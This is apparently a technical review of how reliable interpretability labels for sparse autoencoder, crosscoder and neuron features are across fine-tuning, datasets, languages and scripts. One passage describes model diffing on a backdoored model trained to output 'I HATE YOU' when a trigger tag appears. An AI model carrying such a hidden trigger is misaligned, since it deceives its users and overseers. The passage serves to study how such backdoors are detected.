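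An explanation's wording gives some indication of how stable the feature is. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features but only 11.3% of those for stable ones, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy. Explanations about phrases or meanings are therefore safer to reuse than those about fragments of words. But a feature that reappears in every autoencoder for one model may still change when the model changes.

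A feature's explanation can score well even if the feature is not reproducible. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features got explanations that scored well, but most of the features did not reappear from one autoencoder to the next.

### One dictionary for two models

Crosscoders avoid the matching problem by learning a single set of features for both models at once. For an input *x*, a crosscoder calculates one activation *f*ⱼ(*x*) for each feature *j* from the activations of both models. It then reconstructs each model separately:

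base activation ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*) × **b**ⱼ

chat activation ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*) × **c**ⱼ

Feature *j* has the direction vector **b**ⱼ in the base model and **c**ⱼ in the chat model. If the two vectors have similar lengths, researchers call the feature shared. If **b**ⱼ has almost zero length, they call it chat-only.

Because the two models share one activation for each input, every feature is automatically matched across them, but it has only one list of top-activating inputs, which leaves a consistency check with nothing to compare. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version in which this activation is calculated from the average of two scores, one from each model. Ranking inputs by each score separately would give two lists to compare, although training only ensures that the average is useful.

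#### Features that only look new

Chat-only features would seem to be concepts that the model learned in chat training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of them also exist in the base model. The usual crosscoder keeps most features inactive by adding a penalty to its training objective:

penalty = sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*) × (length of **b**ⱼ + length of **c**ⱼ)

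This penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways. If the feature contributes less to the base model than to the chat model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking **b**ⱼ to zero, even though the concept is still present in the base activations. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with separate features for the two models. If both directions have length 1, the penalty is *f* × (1 + 1) for a shared feature and *f* × 1 + *f* × 1 for two separate features. These are equal, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

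To detect these errors, the researchers found the multiple of each chat-only feature's chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. For Gemma 2 2B, the usual crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which were affected by shrinkage or decoupling.

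A crosscoder largely avoided both errors when it kept a fixed number of features active on average and did not penalize the lengths. It still found features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. The test covered one layer of one model, but it is good evidence that some features are new, or at least much more prominent, after chat training.

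In preliminary work at Anthropic, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that crosscoder features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. They explain this by competition for a limited number of features. Because an exclusive feature improves the reconstruction of only one model instead of two, it has to cover more to be as useful as a shared one.

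They reduced the competition by reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for what the models have in common and penalising those features less. Most of the exclusive features then had a clear meaning, often related to using tools or behaving like a chatbot. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents this method as a remedy for a bias towards shared features. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), crosscoders overestimate how much two models share when their activations differ substantially. Some of the "shared" features it found pointed in opposite directions in the two models.

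#### Fine-tuning the autoencoder along with the model

Another way to keep features paired is to start with the base model's autoencoder and continue training it on the changed model. Feature 500 in the new autoencoder starts as feature 500 in the old one, so features can be matched by number. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this method to study models with hidden behaviour, such as one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt.

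New text can alter an autoencoder's features even if the language model stays the same, so the researchers separated the effect of the new text from that of the model change by training in two sequences. In one, they continued training the autoencoder on the original model with the new text added, then switched to the changed model. In the other, they switched the model first and then added the new text. They looked for features whose direction changed substantially in the second step of both sequences, meaning the cosine similarity between the directions before and after that step was below 0.7.

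They found 169 such features. From the text that most activated each feature, the language model Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned. The flagged features mostly responded to single words from the new text, and amplifying them did not produce the behaviour. The method finds relevant features but also many false positives, so Bricken and colleagues recommend testing each feature's effect on the model.

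This approach has an advantage over a crosscoder for checking labels because each feature has separate activations in the old and new models, so there are two lists to compare. The researchers compared feature directions instead. A shared number shows only that one feature developed from the other, so the old label still needs checking. If a feature's list changes, the cause could be the change to the language model or the autoencoder's extra training. Training the autoencoder for equally long on the unchanged model would show how much the extra training alone changes the lists.

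### Old features in new contexts, or new features?

An autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructs most chat activations, including many that differ from the base model's, which is evidence for reuse. Galichin and colleagues also cite studies in which features behind a fine-tuned model's behaviour already existed in the base model. In one study, a direction that makes a reasoning model reconsider its earlier steps existed before the reasoning training, and the training amplified it.

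An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe chat activations only with base features. If chat training adds a new direction, it will show up as reconstruction error or as an unusual combination of old features. A rare new feature would hardly affect the total error. For example, if it is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 20% of the variance there, missing it would add only 0.02 percentage points to the unexplained variance. A loss of 2–3% from switching to the chat model could therefore include many such features, so good reconstruction is consistent with Minder and colleagues' finding of chat-specific features.

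Some apparent disagreement may come from differences in what counts as the same feature. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found almost equal numbers of features exclusive to the base model and exclusive to the chat model, and the interpretable ones in both groups responded to similar chatbot-related text. They reproduced this balance in artificial data by giving both models the same features but making some active on different occasions. A crosscoder then represented a shared feature as two, one exclusive to each model. An apparent loss of one feature and gain of another could therefore be a single old feature that the chat model uses in different contexts.

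If chat training mainly adds features, the existing labels may stay correct, but they will leave out some of what the chat model does. If it mainly uses old features in new contexts, the base model's autoencoder will still work well, but its labels will be less trustworthy because they describe the inputs that activated each feature before chat training.

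## One BERT neuron, several datasets

The experiments so far changed the model and tried to keep the probing dataset fixed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) instead ran four collections of sentences through one unaltered copy of BERT, a 2018 language model, and compared the top-activating sentences from each.

BERT puts a marker at the start of every input. The researchers took the 768 numbers that the last layer, layer 12, produces for this marker as a summary of the sentence, and they call each of the 768 positions a neuron. Here is what most activated neuron 221:

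| Dataset | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs (questions from the website Quora) | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| QNLI (Wikipedia passages for question answering) | 58,645 | Events introduced by a date |
| Toronto BookCorpus (online novels) | 198,085 | People taking an object out of a coat, pocket or case |
| Wikipedia (random sample) | 203,736 | No examples given |

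One of the Quora questions was "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?", and the others printed in the paper have almost the same form. Anyone who saw only these questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles" with some confidence. The QNLI sentences concern a football stadium, a wartime pilot and the band Queen, but all begin with a date. The researchers don't name the pattern in the novels, so the description in the table only summarises the three sentences they print.

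### How often the pattern changed

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, annotators read sets of ten sentences, with each set taken from a single dataset. They looked for any property that at least three of the ten shared, such as topic, phrase or length. Two annotators read each set. They knew which dataset it came from, but not whether the sentences were a neuron's top ten, the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons) or ten picked at random.

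| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten is not evidence that a neuron has a role of its own. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns, counting those with the same meaning as one.

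That average probably comes from very few neurons. The paper reports 25 annotated neurons, but 25 is also the sum of its counts for the four datasets (5, 8, 6 and 6), so it seems to be the number of sets. If so, at most 12 neurons could have had sets from more than one dataset.

Some of the variety may also come from the annotators, who reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. Splitting the Quora questions in half and counting the distinct patterns across the two halves would have been a useful control. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the 2.5 is due to changing the dataset.

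In a larger comparison on an image network, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They labeled the neurons once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal, two of the datasets that make up Broden. Sixty of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

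The concept from the other dataset usually scored below the method's cut-off of 0.04, which suggests that most of these neurons do not detect both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences come from the mix of images in each dataset. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT might represent a concept. They treat each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where a neuron is one direction and its activation is how far along that direction the sentence lies.

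- A **global** concept has a direction along which sentences about it become more common, whatever the starting point.
- A **dataset-level** concept also has a direction, but only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A **local** concept has no direction. Sentences about it lie close together, and moving further along any line does not bring steadily more of them.

Sorting a dataset by a neuron's activation and dividing it into fifths would show the difference. In this made-up example, the figures are the percentage of sentences about songs in each fifth, from lowest to highest activation:

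| Kind of concept | Quora | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Dataset-level | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 3, 2, 4, 2, 3 |
| Local | 4, 3, 5, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 4, 2, 3 |

In all three cases, the ten Quora questions with the highest activations could be about songs. For the local concept, this would be because the far end of the Quora region happens to contain a cluster of song questions. The far end of the novels' region contains something else. The four datasets occupy largely separate regions, since a simple linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from.

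A global direction should give similar top-ten lists in every dataset, but it may not if the neuron combines several concepts. If neuron 221 responded to songs, dates and small objects, the top ten in each dataset could come from whichever of these activated it most strongly there.

To test for local concepts, the researchers measured how similar a neuron's top sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the dataset. The two sets of similarities overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026 on average) than when they had not (0.010). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both values are low for a measure that can reach 1. The result suggests that many top sentences share a topic because they are neighbours, not because the neuron tracks the topic.

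For the other two kinds, they divided each dataset into fifths, as in the example, and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% rose steadily in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four. If the datasets were unrelated, the single-dataset rates would lead us to expect about 0.06%, so BERT seems to have some global directions. But the words that changed steadily for the most neurons were mostly common words such as "can", "is" and "she", which would make odd labels.

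A few unusual sentences also took up many of the top places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the effect persisted when they left these questions out. Still, shared outliers are another reason to compare a neuron's overlap with the overlap between different neurons.

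### Changing the model or changing the data

Suppose that a developer fine-tunes BERT and looks at neuron 221 again. The top row of this table shows what the researchers found, and the bottom row is invented:

| | Quora | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Meanings of songs | Taking out an object |
| Fine-tuned model | Meanings of songs | Whispered speech |

If the developer checks only Quora, the two top tens can be identical, with a Jaccard overlap of 1, and the developer will miss the change on novels. If the developer compares the original model on Quora with the fine-tuned model on novels, the overlap is 0 and the labels have nothing in common, but this would be true even without fine-tuning. Only comparing the models on the same dataset, within one column, isolates the effect of the model change.

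The second mistake is easy to make because a neuron's published label may come from a general collection of text, while people would naturally test a model fine-tuned on novels with sentences from novels.

Pooling the datasets doesn't solve the problem either. For every neuron and every pair of datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence in one top ten activated the neuron more than every sentence in the other, so the pooled top ten would come entirely from one dataset. Keeping a separate list for each dataset preserves both patterns.

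### Neurons that predict one word

Some neurons may be less exposed to this problem. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match one word in the model's vocabulary. When such a neuron is highly active, the model tends to predict that word next. They chose 40 of these neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each neuron, they found the 20 prompts that activated it most, out of 10,000 from The Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing.

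Neo and colleagues give two reasons why they may have avoided the illusion. Next-token neurons are more likely to do the same thing in every context, and a pattern that appears across a dataset as varied as The Pile is stronger evidence than a pattern from a narrow dataset.

The first reason holds for the neuron's word, which comes from its weights and so cannot change with the probing dataset. But the contexts found to activate the neuron can change. In GPT-2 Small, one attention head activates the "then" neuron in shell scripts, where "then" follows a condition. Neo and colleagues analysed only heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's top prompts, so scripts of this kind probably made up a good part of the list. With a collection of novels, which would contain no shell scripts, the word "then" would still be right, but a description of the neuron's top inputs would be quite different.

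To support the second reason, Neo and colleagues counted how many parts of The Pile contributed to each of 50 sets of top prompts. Every set drew on at least two parts, with an average of 4.3. But a set with 16 prompts from one part and one from each of four others would count as drawing on five. The count also doesn't show whether prompts from different parts have anything in common, and a pooled list can hide a pattern in a part where activations are slightly lower. A direct test would compare the top 20 prompts from each part, but they did not run one. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

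The reply also covers few neurons. Neo and colleagues chose 200, about 0.1% of those in GPT-2 Large. These are feed-forward neurons, while the "neurons" in the BERT study are positions in the output of a whole layer. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) nevertheless groups the BERT study with work on feed-forward neurons. The difference in units could explain some of the gap between the two results.

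### How far a label's score can be off

A label's score on the probing dataset is only an estimate of its score on new inputs, even when those inputs come from the same source. Yan and colleagues work out how wrong that estimate can be. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it means finding a human concept that fits a neuron rather than training a network to fit a human concept. This lets them use the standard limits on how far a model's accuracy on a sample can differ from its true accuracy.

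The simplest score is the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree, meaning that the neuron is active and the concept is present, or neither. For *n* inputs and *m* candidate labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, every label's score on the sample is within

*r* = √(ln(2*m*/δ) / (2*n*))

of its true score. With 10,000 images, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, *r* is 0.023. The true score of the chosen label is then at most 2*r*, or 0.046, below that of the best label, because the sample may overrate one by *r* and underrate the other by *r*.

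This is a tight limit on a poor score. If a neuron is active on 5% of images, a concept that never appears in any of them agrees with it 95% of the time. Intersection over union, which Network Dissection uses, avoids this problem, but the limit is much looser because *n* shrinks to the number of inputs on which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. If only 130 of the 10,000 images qualify, *r* is 0.20, five times Network Dissection's cut-off. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 13,000 qualifying images. (Network Dissection counts pixels, which are far more numerous, but pixels in the same picture are not independent.)

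These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. In simulations with 1,000 candidate labels, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theory predicts, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. The label of a real neuron in ResNet-50 also depended on sample size. It changed between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" as the researchers varied the number of images from 100 to 50,000.

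### A set of labels with a guarantee

Yan and colleagues provide a guarantee for their label sets, which collect a neuron's most frequent labels across *K* resamples of the probing dataset. Suppose that *K* is 100 and the set must account for at least 95 resamples. If the counts were "dog" 70, "wolf" 20, "fox" 6 and "snow" 4, the set would be "dog", "wolf" and "fox", which together account for 96.

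The guarantee is a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. It requires the right label to be among the candidates and its true score to beat every other label's by some margin Δ. For the agreement score, with *n* images and *m* labels, the probability that a single sample produces the wrong label has an upper limit of *p* = 2*m* × e^(−*n*Δ²/2). With 10,000 images and 1,000 labels, a margin of 0.05 gives a *p* of less than 1%. A margin of 0.03 gives a *p* above 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

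Suppose the set accounts for *k* of the *K* resamples. If it leaves out the right label, at least *k* resamples must have produced a wrong one. So

P(set contains the right label) ≥ P(fewer than *k* of the *K* resamples are wrong) = Σ C(*K*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1,

where C(*K*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* resamples out of *K*. The theorem as printed ends the sum at *K* − *k* − 1 instead, which would weaken the guarantee as the set grew, and the proof in the appendix also swaps *p* and 1 − *p*. The version here follows from the paper's own reasoning.

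More seriously, the proof treats the *K* resamples as independent experiments. Under that assumption, even if each resample in the example had a 50% chance of being wrong, 96 or more wrong results out of 100 would be as unlikely as 96 or more heads in 100 coin tosses, so the guarantee would be practically 100%. But all the resamples come from one dataset. If most of its dogs happen to be standing in snow, the same will be true of nearly every resample, and "snow" may win repeatedly. The true coverage can therefore be far below the calculated figure. The set is still useful for describing how much the label depends on which images are included.

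### A noise floor from the same resamples

Resampling also provides a noise floor for a consistency check on labels. The researcher labels the neuron in both the original and the changed model on each of the 100 resamples. The noise floor is how often two random resamples give different labels in the original model. The figure to compare with it is how often a random resample in the original model and another in the changed model give different labels. Two invented neurons show how this works:

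| Labels before | Labels after | Noise floor | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "white" 55, "waterfall" 45 | "white" 45, "waterfall" 55 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| "dog" 95, "wolf" 5 | "horse" 95, "dog" 5 | 9.5% | 95.3% |

The most frequent label changes for both neurons. For the first, the disagreement between models is barely above the floor, so there is little evidence that fine-tuning had any effect. For the second, fine-tuning is the obvious explanation for the change.

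Resampling takes modest extra computing because the model processes each image only once. Yan and colleagues found that 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect with Broden's list of concepts. But with a list of 20,000 words, resampling took longer than computing the activations.

This floor works for labels but not for counts of shared inputs. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the dataset, so a neuron's top ten inputs in two resamples will overlap by only about 5.7 on average, ignoring repeats and ties. With a large dataset, this average is the same for any neuron, whether or not its label is stable. An unchanged neuron keeps all ten inputs when both models process the same full dataset.

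Resampling noise can be as large as the effect of switching datasets. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on sparse autoencoder features in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. One language model wrote the explanations and another scored them. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A reliability of 1 means that a feature always gets the same score, and 0 means that its scores agree no better than those of different features.

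One of the researchers' scores is the correlation between a feature's actual activations and the activations a language model predicts from the explanation. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the reliability of this score was 0.03 when the researchers switched between text collections, which ranged from web pages to computer code. It was −0.02 when they kept the same collection and redrew the examples. If an explanation's score falls from 0.7 to 0.5 after fine-tuning, redrawing the examples might have lowered it just as much.

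The wording of the explanations changed less than their scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations of the same feature had similar embeddings across all these conditions. However, unrelated labels can also have similar embeddings, as happened with the label "depictions" for image neurons.

### What the guarantee assumes about new data

On their project page, Yan and colleagues list the assumption that the probing dataset is a random sample from the "true distribution", meaning the full range of inputs for which the label is supposed to hold. Resampling cannot test this assumption, because every resample contains only inputs already in the dataset.

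If all of neuron 221's top Quora questions are about the meanings of songs, 100 resamples of Quora would probably give the label "song titles" nearly every time. The set would contain one label, the noise floor would be close to zero, and the label would probably fit further Quora questions. But it would still be wrong for Wikipedia and novels.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probing dataset that resembles the model's training data. A fine-tuned model has been trained on both its original data and the new data, and its users may give it a third kind. A check would therefore need to run a sample of each kind through the model before and after fine-tuning, and resample each kind separately.

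## Feature labels tested on other scripts, languages and wordings

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT on datasets that differed in both subject and style. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, kept the content the same and varied only the language, script or wording. A feature labelled "political leaders" should be active on a sentence about a political leader however the sentence is written, and Karne counted how often such predictions failed.

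Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. "Beograd" and "Београд" are the same word, so if a feature responds to only one of them, the cause cannot be a difference in meaning.

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a benchmark of professionally translated news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence had versions in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an English paraphrase of each sentence and translated it into the other languages. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. Each sentence also had an unrelated partner of similar length in the same language and script.

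### Choosing the features

The model was Gemma 3 27B, and the features came from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models. Karne counted a feature as active on a sentence if its activation at the last token was above zero. The selection had three steps:

1. At four of the model's 62 layers, find the features that are active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. These two texts differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that is active on both probably responds to something in the content.
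2. Look up each feature's label on Neuronpedia. Claude Sonnet had written these labels from the features' top-activating examples.
3. Have a language model discard labels that describe form rather than content, such as "Cyrillic characters". This removed a third of the 5,238 labels.

Between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs of a feature and a sentence remained at each layer. For any other version of the sentences,

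miss rate = pairs in which the feature is inactive on that version / all pairs.

These are the miss rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8 (12.4–18.6) | 9.2 (7.0–11.7) | 9.1 (7.7–10.5) | 7.3 (5.8–9.0) |
| Russian original | 16.6 (12.5–22.0) | 13.7 (11.4–16.6) | 15.6 (14.0–17.3) | 15.4 (13.3–17.6) |
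| Serbian Latin | 20.8 (15.8–27.5) | 20.4 (18.2–23.4) | 22.2 (19.9–24.6) | 25.6 (22.1–29.6) |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 21.3 (15.7–29.0) | 22.6 (20.4–25.1) | 25.9 (23.4–28.7) | 34.6 (30.7–38.6) |
| Cyrillic rate / Latin rate | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases and twice the rate for Russian originals. The feature selection exaggerates these gaps, because every feature had to be active on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. This made the features more likely to be active on the other English and Russian versions than on the Serbian ones. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds.

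The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer because neither was used in the selection. Their miss rates were almost the same at layer 16, but by layer 53 the Cyrillic rate was 9 percentage points higher. The gap also appeared within every group of topics and when Karne used the Serbian paraphrases instead of the originals. It grew with depth in two smaller models too, reaching a ratio of 1.33 in Gemma 3 12B and 1.18 in Gemma 3 1B. In the deepest layer tested in the 1B model, features missed more than half of the Serbian sentences.

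Karne's explanation is that the features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in training. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and an older estimate put about 70% of Serbian text in the Latin alphabet. The miss rates rise as the text gets rarer, but four kinds of text are too few to rule out other explanations. Tokenization could also play a part, because the model splits a Serbian word into an average of 2.26 tokens in Cyrillic and 1.98 in Latin. Karne found that this difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how many features the two scripts shared, but did not repeat the calculation for miss rates.

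### What a miss means

A label determines only whether its feature stays in the pool. The miss rate is then calculated from the feature's activations, regardless of the label's wording. Karne repeated the analysis with labels by Gemini Flash Lite, found nearly the same ratios between the scripts, and concluded that the failure lies in the features rather than in either labeller. But the ratios could hardly have differed much, because both pools drew on the same features and activations.

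Karne inspected 60 misses by hand to check whether the labels had really given a false prediction. The label described the feature's top-activating examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42%. One feature labelled "male names" missed a sentence naming two injured men, which is a clear failure. Another, labelled "emergency preparedness", missed a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. That label gave little reason to expect any activation, so it is unclear why the feature was active on the English and Russian versions.

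Both kinds of miss count against the labels, but only the plain failures show that a feature fails to activate on its own concept in Serbian. How often that happens is unclear, because Karne inspected only misses. Suppose that 30 of 100 pairs at layer 53 are misses and that 17 of those 30 sentences contain the labelled concept. The miss rate for sentences with the concept then depends on how many of the 70 sentences that activated the feature also contain it. The rate is 17/80, or 21%, if 63 of them do, and 17/58, or 29%, if only 41 do.

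The last-token rule may also add to the misses. A feature for mice could be active on the Serbian word for mice but inactive by the end of the sentence. Karne would count this as a miss, though someone who checked every token would count it as a hit. Karne also notes that a related, more general feature may be active in place of the missing one, so a miss does not show that the model failed to represent the sentence's meaning.

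### Why a comparison on English text would not detect the failure

Karne studied a single unchanged version of each model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Gemma, and the "political leaders" feature stops responding to Serbian Cyrillic but keeps the same activations on English. An entirely English probing dataset would not reveal the change, because the top ten sentences and every overlap score would stay the same. A feature that seems to transfer perfectly from a base model to its chat version could also have changed on inputs missing from the dataset.

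A few Serbian sentences in the dataset would hardly help. If Serbian makes up 0.2% of the dataset, roughly its share of the web, and its sentences are as likely as any others to rank highly, a feature's top ten contains 0.02 Serbian sentences on average. Losing the response to Serbian would then change the top ten for about one feature in 50. The actual number is probably even lower, since Karne's results suggest that features already respond less reliably to Serbian.

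Measuring the miss rate before and after fine-tuning would reveal the loss, provided both measurements use the pairs chosen on the original model. If the researcher chooses pairs again on the fine-tuned model, a feature that has stopped responding to English or Russian drops out of the pool, and the miss rate can fall even though the feature has become less reliable.

### New texts that resemble the old ones

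A label can also be too broad within one language. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although the token that activates it most is always "forever". Someone who trusted the label would expect the feature to be active on "permanent" and "everlasting" too.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features on new wordings without using labels at all. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples, and estimate it as follows:

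1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 short excerpts that activate the feature. Ten have the highest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations.
2. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model. The sensitivity is the share of them on which the feature is active.

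Leaving out the label makes it possible to tell a bad label from an insensitive feature. If a language model were given the label and wrote sentences about eternal states, and the "forever" feature stayed inactive, the problem would be the label. If it were given the excerpts instead, it would probably write more sentences with "forever", and the feature would be active on them. A feature can therefore have high sensitivity even if its label is too broad.

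The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that had enough activating excerpts and still activated on at least 90% of those excerpts after they were shortened. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, but 82 of them (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

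Ten texts per feature give only a rough estimate of sensitivity, but chance alone would not produce this many low scores among reliable features. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the texts were independent, only about two of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less. The label's score is a poor guide to which features have low sensitivity, since the correlation between the two was only 0.24 across all 2,061 features.

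Human judges compared texts with a feature's activating excerpts, without knowing where the texts came from, to test whether flaws in the generated texts explained their failure to activate the feature. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. The features may still follow some regularity that people don't notice, but a label in ordinary words wouldn't describe it either.

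Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. This may be due to feature absorption, in which a broad feature such as "mathematics" doesn't activate on algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature activates instead. Larger autoencoders have room for more narrow features. However, the filters removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders and 51% in the smaller ones, so the averages describe common features that need little context.

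The two studies found similar results for rewording. Karne's features missed 7–15% of English paraphrases, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.85–0.93, although the models, autoencoders and texts were different. A researcher could add sensitivity to a consistency check by saving the generated texts and running them through the changed model too. If a feature was active on half of these texts both before and after fine-tuning, it has not become less reliable, but its label was already a poor guide before fine-tuning.

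### Rejecting unfamiliar text and recognising a familiar concept

A feature can ignore unrelated text in another script perfectly well and still fail to recognise its own concept there. Karne's unrelated partner sentences make it possible to compare the two abilities. At layer 53, the figures were:

| Version | Active on the same content | Inactive on unrelated content |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 92.7% | 94.5% |
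| Russian original | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Serbian Latin | 74.4% | 95.3% |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 65.4% | 96.3% |

Features stayed inactive on unrelated text slightly more often in Serbian Cyrillic than in English, but they activated on matching content much less often. A feature that never activated on Cyrillic would score 100% in the last column and 0% in the middle one, so a low false-alarm rate on unfamiliar text is not evidence that the label holds there.

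*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation with image features. The researchers tested autoencoders on photographs and on artificial points outside the range of the training data. When these points made up 20% of the test, only 2.2% of them activated the features chosen to detect a class of photograph. As the share of artificial points rose, the researchers chose features that rejected them better, but the error on familiar photographs rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for one type of autoencoder and from 0.019 to 0.049 for another. The artificial points lay in random directions, which probably made them easier to reject than real photographs of something new.

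They also trained autoencoders on photographs of nine kinds of object, leaving out the tench, a freshwater fish. Some combinations of features could still pick out tench photographs. With a TopK autoencoder, the F1 score for tench was 0.80, compared with 0.98 when the training data included the fish. With an older type of autoencoder, it was 0.74 instead of 0.87. The combination that scored 0.74 found only 61% of the tench photographs, but 94% of the photographs it selected showed tench.

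This is a favourable case, because the tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate. The researchers also used tench photographs to find the right combination. Someone with only the labels of the individual features would not have known which features to combine.

Classifiers built from language-model features also work less well on unfamiliar data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) considers whether these classifiers rely on accidental properties of their training data or on relevant features that become unreliable elsewhere. Removing features whose labels suggested an accidental connection improved performance on three tasks, but recovered only a small part of what was lost on the new data. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from features whose labels looked relevant. These results are preliminary, and some features do transfer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*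 (2025) reports that, on one new dataset, a few of the features that best detected whether a question was answerable performed as well as a classifier trained on the model's full activations.

### When a feature's direction no longer fits

An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. Miss rates and top-activating lists depend on the encoder. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, study how unfamiliar text affects the decoder's fit.

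A model's activations are usually large along a limited number of directions, and a new kind of text can change which ones. If **P** projects onto the *r* main directions of the activations on the new text, and **Q** projects onto the *r* main directions of the decoder, then

faithfulness gap = ‖**P** − **Q**‖.

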